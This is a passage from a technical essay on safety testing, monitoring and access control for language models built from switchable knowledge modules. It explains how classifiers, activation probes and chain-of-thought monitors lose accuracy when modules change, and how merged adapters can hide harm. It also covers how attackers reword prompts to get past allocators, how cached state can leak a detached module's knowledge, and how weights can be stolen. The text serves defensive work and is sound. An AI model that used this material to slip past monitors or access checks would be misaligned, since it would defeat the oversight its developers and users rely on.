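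Pooled results can support a claim about each configuration only if all the configurations have the same failure rate. Eleven clean results don't establish that the rates are equal, because each is compatible with any rate up to about 1.1%. A developer needs other evidence, such as a comparison of how the configurations answer the same requests.

Sending the same 272 requests to all eleven configurations uses nearly all of the 3,000 budgeted runs but tries only 272 different requests. If the configurations answer almost identically, the developer learns little more than it would have from testing one. Using new requests for each configuration tests for more kinds of failure but makes differences between configurations harder to see. A reasonable compromise is to send one shared set of requests to every configuration, for comparison, and a separate set to each.

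### False alarms

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer checks whether each configuration refuses less often than an approved reference, using a statistical test that wrongly flags a sound configuration 5% of the time. With eleven independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 0.43.$$

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eleven independent tests have a 43% chance of producing at least one. Tests that share the same requests are not independent, so the 43% is approximate in practice, but the chance for eleven tests can't exceed 55%. With 1,024 configurations, the developer should expect about 51 false alarms even if nothing is wrong.

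The developer could require stronger evidence before flagging a configuration. Lowering the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.45% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but makes a real problem easier to miss. Retesting a flagged configuration on new requests is usually better. The developer should set the retesting rule in advance, since otherwise it is tempting to dismiss every unwelcome result as chance.

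Clean results need a similar correction. Each 1.1% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all eleven bounds at once, the developer has to replace the 3 in the rule of three with about 5.4, which raises each bound to about 2%.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have long had the same problem with programs that have many settings. A tutorial from the US standards agency NIST (2019) gives the example of ten on/off settings, which have 1,024 combinations but only 120 groups of three settings. Testers can avoid trying every combination by using a covering array, a small set of combinations in which every pair or every triple of settings takes all its possible values.

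Two modules, A and B, have four possible settings: both off, only A on, only B on, and both on. A covering array for pairs is a set of tests that includes all four for every pair of modules. NIST gives an example for four on/off settings that needs only five tests. For GRAM, those tests would be the core alone and the core with each of the four combinations of three modules.

For ten modules, six tests are enough, according to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. Their construction is simple. The first test runs the core alone. In the other five, the developer attaches each module three times, choosing a different set of three tests for each module. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each module:

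| Test | Modules attached |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Any two modules appear together at least once, because two sets of three can't fit into five tests without overlapping. Each also appears at least once without the other, because no two modules have the same set. The first test covers the case where both are off.

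Covering every triple of ten modules takes 12 tests, and covering every group of four takes 24. The number of tests grows slowly as modules are added. Twenty modules have over a million configurations, but covering every pair takes only eight tests, according to the formula given by Lawrence and colleagues.

These plans work well for software because most failures depend on very few settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Any test with both conditions finds the fault, whatever the other settings are. In a NASA application described there, a single setting triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two settings triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. Across the applications studied, no failure depended on more than six settings. NIST's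 *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule, but adds that finding every defect is not guaranteed.

### What a covering array can miss

A test plan that covers every pair of modules can still miss a failure that requires three particular modules together. Even in ordinary software, Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

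It is also unclear whether the interaction rule holds for AI models. The faulty program runs its bad code only when both conditions are true, so a tester can trace the failure to two settings. But modules in a language model all add to the same vectors, so a problem could build up gradually as more are attached, without any one pair causing it. This might explain the lower scores of the LoRA model with all four adapters attached. No published study appears to have measured how many modules typically contribute to a failure.

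Other modules can also mask a problem. The six GRAM configurations that Roland and colleagues measured already form a covering array for pairs, meaning they include every on/off combination of any two modules. The core alone has both off, the single-module configurations have one on, and the full system has both on. But virology and cybersecurity appear together only when nuclear physics and Lisp are also attached. If those two suppressed a harmful interaction, a user with only virology and cybersecurity would be the first to encounter it. Testing each of the six pairs on its own would fill this gap. Together with the core alone and the full system, these tests would also cover every on/off combination of any three modules.

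Finally, one run of each test may be enough for a program that usually fails the same way given the same inputs, but a language model may fail only once in several hundred requests, so it needs many runs. If the developer divides 3,000 runs equally among the six configurations in the table and sees no failures, the 500 runs of each configuration put an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate. That bound doesn't cover the other 1,018 configurations, for which the developer has only the argument that failures depend on pairs.

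Covering arrays are therefore most useful to search for problems when users can combine modules freely. They don't help if users may attach only one module at a time, because that rule forbids every configuration in the table except the core. The developer can simply test all eleven permitted configurations instead. Covering arrays also don't help much if users may attach up to two modules. Each permitted configuration then contains at most one pair, so covering every pair takes 45 tests instead of six. Those 45 tests give better evidence, because the developer tests each pair exactly as users will run it.

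### Harm that appears only in combination

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters can be made to look harmless individually but be harmful when merged. Safety approvals for individual modules therefore can't serve as approval for their combination. With ten modules, a developer who has tested the core alone and with each module separately still has no direct evidence about the remaining 1,013 configurations.

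Combinations that cannot run don't need testing, which is a strong practical argument for the one-at-a-time rule. But the rule limits users whose work spans subjects, such as a laboratory that needs virology for its research and cybersecurity to protect its equipment. A developer could allow a short list of named combinations and test each as a separate product. With ten modules, five approved combinations would raise the number of configurations to test from 11 to 16, which is still manageable.

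### Where the count grows again

These totals assume that a module is either on or off. If an operator can also attach one at partial strength, by multiplying its output by a weight $t$ between 0 and 1, the number of configurations is infinite. If the developer allows only the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, ten modules give 41 configurations under the one-at-a-time rule and nearly 9.8 million under free combination.

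Testing a module only when it is off and at full strength may be enough for some purposes. GRAM's score on a module's subject rose steadily with the module's strength, $t$, so a test at full strength should give an upper limit for the intermediate settings. But Roland and colleagues measured only loss, and they varied one module at a time with the others off. Refusals may not change as steadily, because a module at half strength might disrupt them while already supplying useful knowledge, and GRAM's training never runs a module at half strength. A developer who offers partial access should limit it to a few set strengths and test each one.

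Updates also add to the testing. A new core makes all earlier results out of date, because every configuration contains the core. A new version of one module affects only one configuration under the one-at-a-time rule, but 512 of the 1,024 under free combination. If the developer keeps the old and new versions of all ten modules available, the totals rise to 21 and 59,049, and a second version of the core doubles both. Some serving software, including vLLM, lets an operator put new weights under an existing adapter name, so a test record needs to identify the exact version of the core and of every module.

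A task may also pass through several configurations. An agent could analyse a virus with one module attached, then switch to another to write software, keeping its earlier notes. If a task has three stages and any of eleven configurations can run at each stage, there are 1,331 possible sequences. Ordinary covering arrays don't account for these sequences. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that testing every small combination can substitute for exhaustive testing only if the program's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A language model's behaviour does depend on what came before, because each new answer draws on the text already in its context. Testing the virology and software configurations separately would not show what the software configuration does with notes written by the virology configuration.

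## What changes for monitoring when the module changes?

A monitor flags requests, answers or internal activity that look dangerous while a model is in use. Its developer sets it up with examples from a particular model and group of users, and changing the module can change both. When a vaccine laboratory gets the virology module, its staff ask different questions than the public does, and the model's internal activity is different when it processes them.

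### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A text classifier scores each request or answer, and the system flags any text whose score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer runs the classifier on harmless text and finds the score that only a small share of it, such as 0.1%, reaches. The classifier doesn't use the main model's weights, which makes it easier to reuse across models, as Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Attaching a new module mainly changes which texts the classifier receives, and any given text still gets the same score.

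Suppose that on general traffic one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 1,000 are harmful and the monitor flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the monitor catches a share $r$ of those and falsely flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

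$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Now suppose the developer uses the same classifier and threshold for the virology configuration. Laboratory staff routinely ask how viruses spread and escape immunity, so ordinary requests resemble the dangerous ones. If the false-flag rate rises to 5%, the classifier produces about 500,000 false flags alongside the same 900 correct ones, and only 0.2% of flags are correct. A laboratory that sends 10,000 requests a month would generate about 500 flags, and about one would be correct. One request in 200 would have to be harmful for flags to be correct as often as they are on general traffic.

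The figures above are assumptions, including the fiftyfold rise in false flags. Measured increases are smaller but still large. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and in one model it flagged 5.3% of harmless prompts written to sound unsafe. With a fivefold rise, about 1.8% of the flags in the example would be correct. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a threshold set to produce 5% false flags on one safety benchmark produced up to 79.5% on another. Both studies used probes on internal activations, but a text classifier with a fixed threshold has the same weakness.

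The developer therefore has to set a threshold for each configuration, using harmless requests from the people who will use it. A new threshold may not be enough, and a virology configuration may also need a classifier trained on virology requests. In the vision-language study, the transferred monitors caught only about 7% to 15% of harmful cases even when the researchers used the test answers to choose the best threshold, while monitors trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%.

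What counts as a harmful request also differs between public and laboratory users. Roland and colleagues note that developers have to retune classifiers for every release. A modular model is in effect several releases, so its developers would have to tune classifiers for each configuration.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the vectors inside a model. It can detect information that never appears in the text, and it adds little delay. If $h$ is the vector at some layer, the probe calculates the score $s = w \cdot h + b$ and raises a flag when $s$ reaches a threshold $T$. Training fixes $w$ and $b$, and the developer chooses $T$ using harmless prompts.

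Attaching a module changes $h$. In the simplest case, it adds the same vector $d$ to the activity for every prompt, so every score moves by $w \cdot d$. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones by the same margin, but a different share of prompts reaches the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Moving every score up by one standard deviation raises false flags to about 9%. Moving every score down by one standard deviation cuts false flags to 0.04%, but the monitor also misses many more harmful prompts.

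Duan tested how well probes still classify prompts after a model changes. He trained the probes on two assistants, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. He then froze the probes and tested them on twelve altered versions of the models. He measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

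With a LoRA adapter attached, the probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests and ended below 0.70 in 14%. Quantization, which stores the same weights with less precision, caused a drop of 0.05 or more in at most 3% of tests. Results were almost the same whether the adapter was merged into the weights or attached at run time, so the drop came from the change in weights, not from how the operator served them. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. *SaLoRA* (2025) found a similar effect in Llama-2-chat-7B, where a safety probe lost more than 10% of its accuracy at every layer after LoRA fine-tuning.

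The information usually survived the change, since new probes that Duan trained on the altered models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. He also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new vectors back to the old ones, and keeps the original probe. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in his test, though he counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70.

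AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can't show how many prompts a deployed monitor will flag. Shire and Kim measured this directly. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold at 1% false flags, and then replaced the model with a later public version. Four of their 18 main comparisons show the range of results:

| Change of model | False flags multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
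|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to assistant | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last post-training step | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, false flags rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's multiplier is slightly higher than the ratio of these percentages because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the prompts. In the last row, the monitor's detection rate fell by half while its AUC hardly changed. False flags at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

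Shifts in the harmless scores explain most of the change in false flags. In a later set of 63 comparisons, Shire and Kim used the new average and spread of those scores to predict the change, and were within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. When they used only the shift in the average, they were that close in 73%.

The two studies disagree about how often AUC falls. This may be partly because Shire and Kim's main comparisons covered only harmful prompts and used each probe's best layer, while Duan tested six layers and included the fragile probes for personal information. Either way, developers need to retest each probe, including its threshold, after every change of adapter.

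An adapter's training data also affects how often a probe raises false flags. Shire and Kim trained adapters of the same size for Mistral-7B on different data. After 25 training steps, an adapter trained on general instructions raised false flags to 1.6 times the target at the worst layer, while one trained on safety data raised them to 21 times. The safety adapter moved the model's activity further, and more of that movement was in the direction the probe measured. A developer who has checked a probe with the cybersecurity module therefore still has to check it with the virology module.

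The remedy that takes the least work is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them reached, which brought the false-flag rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. With ten modules and only one allowed at a time, resetting takes 11,000 short runs, far less work than the elicitation tests for the same configurations. Duan's repair is a poor substitute here, because one common version of it left the false-flag rate wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case that Shire and Kim tried.

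Resetting the threshold corrects only the false flags. After the first change in the table, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%. The developer therefore also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure detection. The stored harmless prompts should come from the configuration's own users, for the same reason as with text classifiers.

None of these experiments used a model trained with its modules from the start. GRAM's training makes the core predict general text well with or without a module, but similar predictions can come from different internal activity. A probe might transfer better between GRAM configurations than between a model and its fine-tuned version, which would be easy to test.

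### Models that read the chain of thought

Some assistants write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can check it for signs of a harmful plan. The developer calibrates this monitor on reasoning from a particular configuration of the assistant, including cases of known misconduct, and chooses how suspicious a passage must be to be flagged.

A module could change what the model writes down. Without the virology module, a model might have to search for a fact or derive it in several visible steps. With the module attached, it may recall the fact directly and write only the conclusion. The configuration with the most dangerous knowledge could then leave the shortest record of how it used that knowledge. Technical vocabulary could also make an ordinary plan look suspicious to a monitor calibrated on general conversations.

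Both effects are conjectures, and testing them requires a modular assistant. Once one exists, a developer could give every configuration the same set of tasks, including some designed to tempt it to misbehave, and compare how often the monitor detects the misbehavior.

### Does the monitor need the missing knowledge?

A conversation with a core that has no virology module may still contain dangerous virology, for example when a user supplies the knowledge in the prompt. If the monitor is a copy of that core, it may not recognise which details are dangerous.

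Research on offensive text supports this concern. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on data with different amounts of toxic text removed. The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic training data made models more toxic without steering but less toxic after steering, which pushes a model's internal activity away from unwanted output. The researchers expected this benefit only up to a certain amount of toxic data.

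A monitor needs little technical knowledge to recognise an insult, or to notice some dangerous requests from their wording or stated purpose. Specialist knowledge matters more for recognising a step in making a virus more transmissible, when the request looks routine and only an expert would see what it adds to the rest of the conversation. The loss in detection when a virology monitor's training data exclude virology has not yet been measured.

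A developer who uses a separate monitor can avoid the problem by attaching the virology module to the monitor and leaving it off the model that answers the user. The module adds little computation, but running a second model on each request adds much more. The monitor should return only a flag, because a written explanation of why a request is dangerous could give the user the missing knowledge. A monitor built on the same core as the answering model may share that model's weaknesses.

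This option isn't available for a probe on the answering model, because the probe can use only the distinctions present in the core's activity. A core that never learned virology may process a dangerous virology request and a routine one in much the same way. The developer can add a text monitor that has the module attached or accept that the probe covers less.

### Using the attached module as information

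A monitor for an ordinary model has to infer from the text which abilities a request draws on, but the software serving a modular model can send the monitor a record of which module is attached for each request. (Whether an outsider can trust that record is a separate problem.) The monitor can then apply the threshold and rules for that configuration and detect requests that don't fit, such as a long series of virology questions from a user whose task calls only for the cybersecurity module.

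Detaching a module also reduces the harm from a missed request. In the example above, the monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If those requests concern virology and elicitation tests have shown that the core can't help with it, most of the 100 users gain little. A developer could reasonably shift some reviewers' time from the public's virology questions to the few laboratories with the virology module.

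Wang and colleagues suggest another advantage, which is that the experts their model, EMO, selects for each token show which parts of the model a request is using. A developer might want to look more closely if a mathematics question strongly activates experts associated with creative writing or low-quality web pages. The researchers propose this kind of monitoring as future work and report no test of it.

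The EMO paper's measurements give the idea some support. The paper compares the average pattern of expert use across 24 subjects, using a score where 1 means identical patterns. Most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in a standard model but below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers, so an out-of-place subject should be easier to notice in EMO. But expert use is unlikely to reveal intent, because a request to make a virus more dangerous would probably use the same experts as a request for a vaccine.

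GRAM gives less information of this kind because the operator's switches stay the same for the whole request. A developer might be able to measure the size of the vector the virology module adds at each token and treat a large vector as a sign that the model is using virology. Even if this worked, it would have the same difficulty with intent.

### Cached computation

If the operator changes the module between stages of an agent's task, some of the first module's work can remain in memory.

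For every token, each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses to retrieve information from that token when it processes later ones. Serving software stores these vectors in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token (*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, 2025). In GRAM, a module changes the vectors passed to later layers, so most of the cache depends on which module was attached when the model processed the text. If the operator detaches the virology module but keeps the cache, the core continues from vectors that the module helped to produce.

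The resulting mixture can work well enough that nobody notices. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, let a 1.7-billion-parameter model process mathematics questions without its mathematics adapter, then attached the adapter for the prompt's last token and the answer. The model solved 49.8% of the questions this way and 54.4% with the adapter on throughout. With a second trained adapter, the loss was only 0.8 points. Without any adapter, the model solved 8.4%, but it reached the length limit on every question, so that figure may understate its ability.

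Access control depends on the opposite case, in which the operator removes the module and keeps the cache. Rajput's result is a little reassuring because most of the adapter's benefit came while the model was writing the answer, but the task was arithmetic reasoning. If the virology module has already retrieved a fact while processing the question, the cached vectors may still contain it. Until someone measures this, a developer can't assume that detaching a module mid-conversation has the same effect as never attaching it.

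The simplest solution is to delete the cache whenever the module changes and reprocess the conversation. On Rajput's hardware, the base model took about 0.4 seconds to reprocess 8,192 tokens. The computation grows with longer histories and more users, so engineers have reasons to avoid this.

Other solutions restrict where the modules can act. *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (Yue, Su and colleagues, 2026) attaches modules only to the last layer's MLP, after all the attention layers, so the cached keys and values for a given text are the same with or without them. A probe at an earlier layer would also get the same input either way. But such a module can't influence what the earlier layers do. *LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also confines changes to the final block. When a new version of an adapter arrives, it updates that block's cache exactly.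 For 32 sessions of about 8,000 tokens each, this was on average 69 times faster than reprocessing the full histories.

In *Activated LoRA* (2025), the adapter switches on only at a chosen point in the text. The cache from before that point is identical to the base model's, but neither the base model nor another adapter can properly reuse the cache from the adapter's answer. An operator using this design would keep the earlier cache and recompute the rest.

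Keeping the cache when the module changes also affects probes. The model's activity then comes partly from the old configuration and partly from the new one, so a probe threshold set for either may be wrong.

### Text and agents

Deleting the cache doesn't remove text from the conversation, so the core can still read any laboratory protocol the virology configuration wrote before the operator detached the module. Some systems pass text between modules by design. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a model with several LoRA adapters that uses 192-token summaries to carry information from one adapter's part of a conversation to another's.

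A developer could label each passage with the configuration that wrote it and keep applying the virology rules while any passage written with the virology module remains in the conversation. This would often be too strict, because harmless sentences would get the same label as dangerous ones. A monitor with the virology module could instead inspect the notes at each switch. This would be less restrictive, but it would depend on the monitor noticing any dangerous content.

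The same problem arises when several agents work together. Suppose one agent has the virology module, another has the cybersecurity module, and they share a folder. Each deployment obeys the one-at-a-time rule, yet together the agents have both capabilities. Monitoring only one agent's work would show just a biological question or just a programming task. Someone has to monitor the messages and files passed between the agents, with a threshold calibrated on that combined traffic. For access control, the developer should treat the group as one deployment that has both modules.

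## Who decides which module is attached, and how can an outsider check it?

The operator of a modular model has to choose a configuration for every request. The choice can depend on who sent the request, what it contains, or both. A customer or auditor may later want proof that the server ran the chosen configuration, and the model's answers alone are rarely enough to prove it.

### Monitor, allocator and enforcer

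Rauba and colleagues split the decision among three components. A monitor turns each request $x$ into signals $s(x)$, such as a risk score or the user's role. An allocator, written $\phi$, turns those signals into a privilege setting $g$. An enforcer applies the setting inside the model. In their design $g$ is the rank of the weight matrices, while in GRAM it would be the list of switches. Because of this split, an auditor can check the rule for granting privilege separately from whether the server followed it.

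The allocator's task is to use the least privilege that still achieves a required average score $u_0$:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y[r(x,y)] \ge u_0,$$

where $g(x) = \phi(s(x))$, $y$ is the model's answer and $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score between 0 and 1.

This objective doesn't measure harm. One of the allocators Rauba and colleagues tested starts at a low rank and raises it step by step while the model is uncertain of its answer. They tried it on Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, which had to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced. For accuracy targets of 90% and 95%, the allocator used less rank on average than a single fixed setting, but it needed extra passes through the model. The same rule would do the opposite of what access control requires. A core without virology is uncertain about virology questions,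 so the allocator would grant more privilege. A developer therefore needs to set a ceiling for each user and let the allocator choose only below it. Rauba and colleagues mention ceilings for individual requests, but the allocators in their experiments used only the prompt.

Lowering the rank had uneven effects. On a puzzle about which of two strings is longer, the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 99.3% at full rank to 71.5% at the lowest rank tested. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost only a few points on the same kind of puzzle. A low setting is therefore no evidence that a model has lost a particular ability, and an evaluator has to measure the ability at that setting.

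Lowering the rank of selected blocks was more precise. It reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on chemistry exam questions, or on chemistry and biology together, without measurably reducing its accuracy on other subjects. Probes also recovered much less information from the model's internal activity at low rank, which suggests that lowering the rank did more than block the answers. But Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may restore suppressed capabilities.

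They also argue that restricting the model is better than filtering its answers, because an attacker can keep asking until a rare harmful answer gets through the filter. Asking again doesn't help if the model can't produce the answer at its current privilege. However, an allocator that decides from the prompt has the same weakness as a filter. If it wrongly grants full privilege to 0.1% of an attacker's rewordings, an attacker who tries a thousand has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule based on the account gives the same result every time. This is a good reason to give only verified users access to dangerous modules, and to use the prompt only to reduce their access.

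### The case for verified users

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues for verifying users. His example of a dual-use request is asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A system that judges only text can't identify who is asking, because an attacker can invent any background story in the chat. Attackers can also split a plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions and ask them one at a time.

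Wybitul proposes that experts sort sensitive topics into categories by risk and set a verification requirement for each. In his biology example, anyone can access basic knowledge, but users need an identity check for protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR and a biosafety certificate for information about viral surface proteins. The system refuses by default if the user lacks the right credential. He estimates that an identity check has a one-time cost of less than $2 per user, and expects it to help mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators.

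His argument is strongest when a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, because legitimate users then lose nothing and some gain access. Safety still depends on the check stopping attackers. A biosafety certificate is evidence that someone can handle pathogens safely, but it can't establish what they intend to do with them.

Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely would burden some users. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He compares this with the roughly 0.5% of queries that one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses. The burden would be uneven, because a virologist would face the check all day while most people would never see it. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could lose access altogether,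 so Wybitul suggests manual approval for them.

Wybitul also sketches a version with modules. If the model activated its virology module while answering, the system would check whether the user had permission and, if not, stop the answer. An attacker who prevented the module from activating would avoid the check but also lose the module's knowledge. Wybitul calls this method entirely theoretical. It would also miss anything the core could answer by itself, and GRAM's core does learn from some virology texts.

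GRAM reverses the order and requires permission before attaching the module, so no unauthorised request runs with it, even briefly. But a GRAM module covers a whole subject, while Wybitul's categories separate CRISPR protocols from viral surface proteins within biology. A laboratory with the virology module gets everything in it, from routine to dangerous, so the provider still needs a monitor with rules for that configuration.

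### Access decisions in current services

Some providers already make similar decisions about whole models rather than modules. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes classifiers that look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that area. Users can regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. In Rauba and colleagues' terms, the classifier is the monitor, the rule about verified accounts is part of the allocator, and the software that picks a model is the enforcer.

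OpenAI controls access to later models in similar ways. In its developer documentation, it tells customers of GPT-6 Cyber to set up a project and a list of permitted network addresses before sending requests, and warns that it may temporarily revoke access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI's help pages describe extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests to certain GPT-5.6 models, along with an offer to retry with a faster, possibly less capable model.

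If the classifier flags a programmer by mistake, rerouting to another model leaves the programmer with a weaker model for the whole task, including the parts unrelated to security. With a modular model, the provider could detach only the cybersecurity module. Mistaken flags would disrupt users' work less, so the provider could set a more cautious threshold.

### One request from the laboratory

Suppose a researcher at the vetted vaccine laboratory asks the question about antibodies, and the provider uses a GRAM model under the one-at-a-time rule.

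The provider's software first checks the account's credentials. A valid key proves only that the sender has it, and the sender could be a former employee, a thief or an automated agent that a colleague left running. A list of permitted network addresses makes a stolen key harder to use. A separate identifier for each person lets the provider suspend one user without cutting off the whole laboratory.

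Next, the software looks up which modules the account may use. The permission may be out of date because the virology project ended last year, or too broad because the provider approved the institution without asking which staff needed access. Tying each permission to a named project and an expiry date reduces both problems. The provider must also decide what to do if the permission database is unavailable. For agents that need approval to act, OpenAI's documentation recommends failing closed, which means denying the action when nobody can review it. For a modular model, failing closed would mean running the core without any modules.

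The server then attaches the virology module and leaves the other three off. This step can go wrong even if the permission was correct. An operator may have replaced the module's weights without changing its name. A server that handles many users at once may apply one user's module to another user's request. A cache may still hold results computed under a different configuration. To guard against routing errors, the software that checks permissions can add a signed permit to the request, naming the account, the module and an expiry time. If the server attaches a module only when it finds a valid permit, a public request that reached it by mistake would run on the core alone.

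Finally, the system logs the time, the account, the exact versions of the core and module, and the position of every switch. The server that does the computation should write this entry, because the software that checked the permission can record only the configuration it requested, so its log would miss any mistake in attachment. The log is sensitive because it links named scientists to their research questions. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and privacy-preserving tools for analysing such records.

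### Theft, insiders and open release

These checks apply only to requests that pass through the provider's software. Someone who steals the complete weights file can attach any module they like, so measurements of how little the core knows become irrelevant. A provider can reduce the damage by encrypting each module separately and giving its key only to the servers that need it. A thief who broke into the public servers would then get only the core.

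A drawback of separate storage is that a module is much smaller than the model, so it is easier to copy. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, each module is only about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight. A module does little without the core it was trained with, so stealing one matters most if the attacker can also get the core. A developer who publishes the core therefore has to protect the unpublished modules more carefully.

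An insider may be able to use the virology module without stealing it. An employee who can edit the permission database can give an account access to it, and an engineer who controls the server can attach it directly. The provider can require two people to approve such changes and record them in a log that neither person can alter.

Open release is simpler in one respect, because the developer can delete the modules before publishing the weights. Publishing the full file with the switches set to 0 would give no protection, since anyone could set them to 1. The elicitation tests described earlier estimate how much work an attacker would need to restore the deleted capabilities. If that estimate turns out to be too high, the developer can't withdraw the published core.

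### Requests on the wrong server

Providers sometimes send requests to the wrong servers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on August 5, 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a context window of 1 million tokens. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse on August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of the model's requests were misrouted. About 30% of users of the programming tool Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

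Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Some users were affected more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on September 18.

The fault lowered the quality of answers and gave nobody a forbidden capability. But it gave users a configuration not meant for them, and the same kind of error could expose a module. Out of 10 million requests, an error rate of 0.8% would mean 80,000 sent to the wrong server, and even 0.0004% would mean 40. Sticky routing would also help an attacker, who could continue a whole conversation with the module attached after one misrouted request.

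Anthropic says its engineers took weeks to find the cause for three reasons. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other faults overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, but these could miss an exposed module because a model with extra knowledge may still give good answers.

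A post on the forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), describes a possible later case. A user noticed that the model had become slower and "very different", turned on detailed logging, and found that GPT-5.2 had answered a request on February 12, 2026. This could have been the deliberate rerouting that OpenAI describes, triggered correctly or by mistake, or an unrelated error. The log shows which model answered but not why. A useful log for a modular model would record both the configuration and the rule that selected it.

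### Hashes, manifests and logs

To check which configuration ran, an auditor needs an exact way to identify it. Each part can be identified by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. A developer with one core and ten modules needs only eleven hashes to identify the parts of all 1,024 configurations. A full description must also include the strength of each module, the serving software and the numerical precision, since storing the weights at lower precision changes the hash and slightly changes the answers.

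A matching hash proves that the auditor has the same file as the developer, but not that a server used that file for a particular request or that the file called "virology" contains all of the model's virology knowledge.

A manifest is a list of approved hashes. The developer can also include the permitted combinations and the test results for each. The developer or an auditor signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change. Servers can be set to reject any module whose hash is missing from the manifest, which stops an operator from replacing weights under an old name. The signature doesn't show that a module is safe, because a developer can sign a manifest that lists a badly tested one. A server could also accept an old manifest that still lists a withdrawn module, so manifests need version numbers and expiry dates.

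Request logs connect the approved files to actual use. To make them hard to alter afterwards, the provider can calculate a new code for every entry $e_t$ from that entry and the previous code:

$$H_t = \text{hash}(H_{t-1}, e_t).$$

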